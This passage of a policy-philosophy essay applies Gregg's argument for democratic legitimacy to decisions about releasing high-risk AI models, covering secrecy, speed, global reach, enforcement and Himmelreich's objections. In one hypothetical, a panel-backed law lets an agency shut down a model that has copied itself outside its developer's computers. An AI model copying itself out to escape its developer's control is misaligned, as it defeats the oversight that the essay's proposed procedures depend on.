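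The board had shown that a committee can publish its reasoning without revealing the secret. Anyone could read its judgement that the risks outweighed the benefits, and dispute it. But the question was partly about values, and all the voting members were experts. They later split, which suggests that expertise did not settle the question.

Citizens could have helped to weigh the risks and benefits of the virus research without knowing how to alter a virus. They would have needed to know how likely misuse was and how much the research might achieve. Gregg cites Hurlbut, who similarly thinks people can have an informed discussion of genetic engineering without fully understanding the science of gene editing. A panel on AI could likewise learn that a model had made novices four times as likely to produce a workable plan for an attack, without reading any of the plans.

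The government could vet a panel's members so that they could see everything and check whether a summary was honest. But vetting might exclude people with criminal records or close relatives abroad, which would make the panel less representative. Its members also couldn't tell anyone else what had persuaded them, which would make Lafont's objection harder to answer. It would be better for a large panel to work from a published summary while a few members with security clearance, helped by experts the company did not choose, checked that it omitted nothing important. American judges can already let a jury see a summary in place of a classified document.

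Trade secrets are an easier problem, because keeping them protects a company's profits rather than the public. Drug companies routinely show regulators confidential data. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* defends a "partially open" approach to AI, which could include public reporting, access for regulators and controlled access for researchers. A legislature could require all three.

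A few reasons would be dangerous to publish in any form. If a regulator delayed a model's release because the model had found a flaw in software that hospitals use, publishing that reason would alert attackers before anyone could repair the flaw. The regulator would have to explain its decision later, and the public would have to trust it until then. In other cases, secrecy is a practical obstacle.

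### Assemblies and release dates

The Cambridge board and the French convention each took about four months, and France then took three more years to pass a law. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and held back its successor within a month. An assembly that began studying one model might report after the company had replaced it. Gregg's second premise is that society needs a binding decision, but a decision cannot bind anyone if it comes after the release.

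In Tech Policy Press' *The participatory turn: side road or highway*, supporters of public participation complain that people often sideline it as too slow, complex or costly. The objection about slowness is fair if the public must judge every model, but much weaker if a panel sets a limit for a whole class of models in advance, as in the hypothetical cyberattack example.

Emergencies are harder because officials may have only hours to act, but the public can still decide beforehand what officials may do. For example, a panel might recommend a law allowing an agency to shut down a model for thirty days if two independent evaluators confirm that it has copied itself outside its developer's computers. The agency would have to publish its reasons for extending the order and get the legislature's approval for anything more drastic. The panel would meet again afterwards to judge whether officials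 had followed the law.

A government may adopt such limits too late. In June 2007, the American biosecurity board proposed a framework for overseeing research that people could misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the framework had still received no official response in late 2011, when the bird flu dispute began. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the White House issued a policy on 29 March 2012, during the dispute. Two years later, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

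Limits can also go out of date or fail to cover what happens. A panel could revise them every year and, for events nobody foresaw, allow officials to take only reversible steps. These arrangements would fail if AI began to improve itself so quickly that last year's limits no longer made sense, but otherwise they answer most of the objection about speed.

AI might also make deliberation faster. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of a simulated vote. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and were less divided afterwards. A round on one question took about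 fifteen minutes.

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) thinks that AI tools could support structured discussion among tens of thousands of people. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But Weinberg warns that summaries tend to lose unusual views and exaggerate agreement. If 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put their concern in a vague category or leave it out. In a consultation about AI risk, those 200 might be hospital technicians who noticed a danger that everyone else missed.

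A few AI laboratories and technology firms control most of the tools for collecting and summarising public comments. This creates a conflict of interest, because a developer's own model might summarise what the public thinks about releasing the developer's next model. Weinberg recommends testing independently whether a tool preserves minority views, and letting participants see how it classified their comments. An organiser could also use a tool from a company with no stake in the decision. Even a perfect tool would only speed up the collecting and summarising, and people would still need time to question a witness, think about the answer and change their minds.

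### Beyond the state

Gregg says people accept a procedure either directly, for instance by voting, or indirectly, by being born into a political community and freely remaining in it. A nurse in Nairobi has done neither in the United States, so his third premise, that people can agree on a procedure, does not extend to her, even though an American AI model may put her patients at risk.

Gregg acknowledges in a note that "the democratic element may well drop out after the domestic level", and not only because large groups are harder to manage. He considers it implausible today that people from around the world could help decide how to regulate gene editing. Some international problems, such as access to certain medicines, also need immediate responses, which are unlikely to be democratic because democratic procedure is slow, uncertain and inefficient. In another note he suggests that international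 decisions may call for procedures other than the ones he discusses.

For gene editing, these concessions leave a minor gap in the theory. Gregg's example is medical tourism, in which patients travel to countries with weak rules for treatments they cannot get at home. The gap is much more serious for AI, because those patients expose themselves to the risk by travelling, while a dangerous AI model can harm people who stayed at home and never heard of it.

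The bird flu dispute was also global, since a pandemic would have crossed every border. The board's chair said that the United States did not mean to dominate an essentially global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yet an American board gave the advice on research done partly in the Netherlands, and no international body had the authority to overrule the journals.

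A national procedure can legitimize a decision to block the release of a high-risk AI system more easily than a decision to approve it. If Americans block a release through a fair procedure, they mainly restrict their own companies, which they are entitled to do. Foreigners may lose a useful product, and some may lose a cure, but people usually have a stronger claim not to be endangered than to be helped. If Americans approve a release, they impose a danger on people in other countries who had no vote.

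More money and time would allow for translators, travel and a larger global assembly. But they would not create a worldwide community that had accepted a common procedure, and people living under some governments would still not be free to speak in the assembly. Gregg's argument therefore fails if anyone uses it to claim that a decision binds the whole world. Hearing foreigners' objections would be much better than ignoring them, but it would not oblige those foreigners to accept the result.

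### Licences, grants and a race

A British fertility clinic has to comply with a decision because the regulator can take away its licence. An American university that ignores safety rules may lose its public grants. Developers of frontier AI mostly spend private money, and a company that stops development may fall behind its rivals. These differences weaken the premise that society can make a binding decision about AI.

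The biosecurity board had no legal authority over the bird flu papers, but the journals held them back while the argument continued. In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting a year. They worked in a small field and relied heavily on public funders, so they had good reason to care what governments thought. It would be unwise to expect the same restraint from AI companies that have promised their investors large returns.

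Companies can give up some of their power voluntarily. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels", with milestones that organisations can use to make their decisions about AI more democratic and that others can use to evaluate them. Critics could use the scale to show that a company's survey is less democratic than the company claims, but the company would still choose how democratic to become. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participatory exercises convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics" and should not try to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the related complaint that private companies now set norms for very large numbers of people outside the institutions that the public recognises as having authority.

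The best reply is that legislatures created medicine's licences, and applied them to private clinics and drug companies as well as public hospitals. A legislature could also require a licence to train or release an AI model above a certain capability. Inspectors could probably locate a frontier developer more easily than a small biology laboratory, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre.

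Supporters of the companies may answer that such a law would let undemocratic countries win the AI arms race. In an article for Publix, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann describes the argument that only the big companies have the knowledge, resources and speed to win that race "on our behalf". She replies that anyone who cares about democratic legitimacy should ask how to increase direct democratic control over AI, as well as how to make it safe.

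That reply does not address the fear that a rival will win the race, which a panel ought to consider before it decides. The race affects which decision would be wise, but it does not give a company the right to decide for everyone else. Enforcement within a country is therefore a practical problem that legislation could solve. That legislation would not bind foreign developers, who would need a treaty or some other reason to cooperate, such as the trust that Landemore and Tang hope to build.

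### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

Some critics would see no need for a new procedure even if there were no practical obstacles. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation would not answer any real demand for legitimacy, would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He adds that it would create moral oversights of its own and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the call.

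The objection about legitimacy is the most fundamental, because if AI doesn't need democratic legitimation, Gregg's procedure has no legitimacy to supply. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) explain that Himmelreich gives three conditions, any of which would show that something needs democratic legitimation, including coercing people and having pervasive effects on their lives. Himmelreich thinks AI never has pervasive effects by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already has the relevant power. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social networks and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms. High-risk models are a clearer exception, because a system that can break into well-defended computers gives its developer a new power to endanger strangers.

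Wielinga and Buijsman respond to the objection about duplication by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Himmelreich's point about duplication has some force in the European Union, where the Commission can already restrict a dangerous model. It has less force in the United States, where in December 2026 there was little binding law for a new procedure to duplicate.

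Himmelreich worries that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and concentrating on how to govern AI, since helping to design it takes more of their labour. Schuster and Kilov are also concerned about the resources that participation requires. They prefer indirect democratic oversight, though they think AI might eventually make direct participation more efficient. The burden depends heavily on how often the public has to meet. A hundred people meeting for nine weekends would give 1,800 days in total, which is very little for a country to devote to a limit that covers a whole class of models but far too much for every new chatbot.

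The charge of moral oversight is fair, since a panel can easily neglect a small group that isn't in the room. Reserved seats and expert witnesses reduce this danger but don't remove it. The remaining objection is mainly about a different problem from the one frontier models pose. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich thinks that cases such as discriminatory hiring software motivate the calls for democratization, but doubts that democracy would fix them. Wielinga and Buijsman think it would help, but concede that there may be better remedies. The people whom a frontier model endangers object that somebody imposed the risk without asking them, and giving them a say responds directly to that complaint.

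In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, though they accept that democratizing it may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding participation. An agency that published its reasons, heard objections and answered to elected politicians would fit this aim. It would also carry out most of the tasks in a combined procedure, so the remaining dispute is whether the agency needs a citizens' panel as well.

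Some evidence suggests that good explanations from officials may not be enough. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss the result and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Participants may have valued having a say, or may have found that they could not improve on the algorithm's answer. In either case, the experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and the stakes were far lower than in a decision about a dangerous model.

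Himmelreich might be satisfied if a legislature itself set the limit on risk after listening carefully to the people who would bear that risk. Gregg would lose the random selection and weekends of study, but the people bound by the limit could still vote out the politicians who set it.
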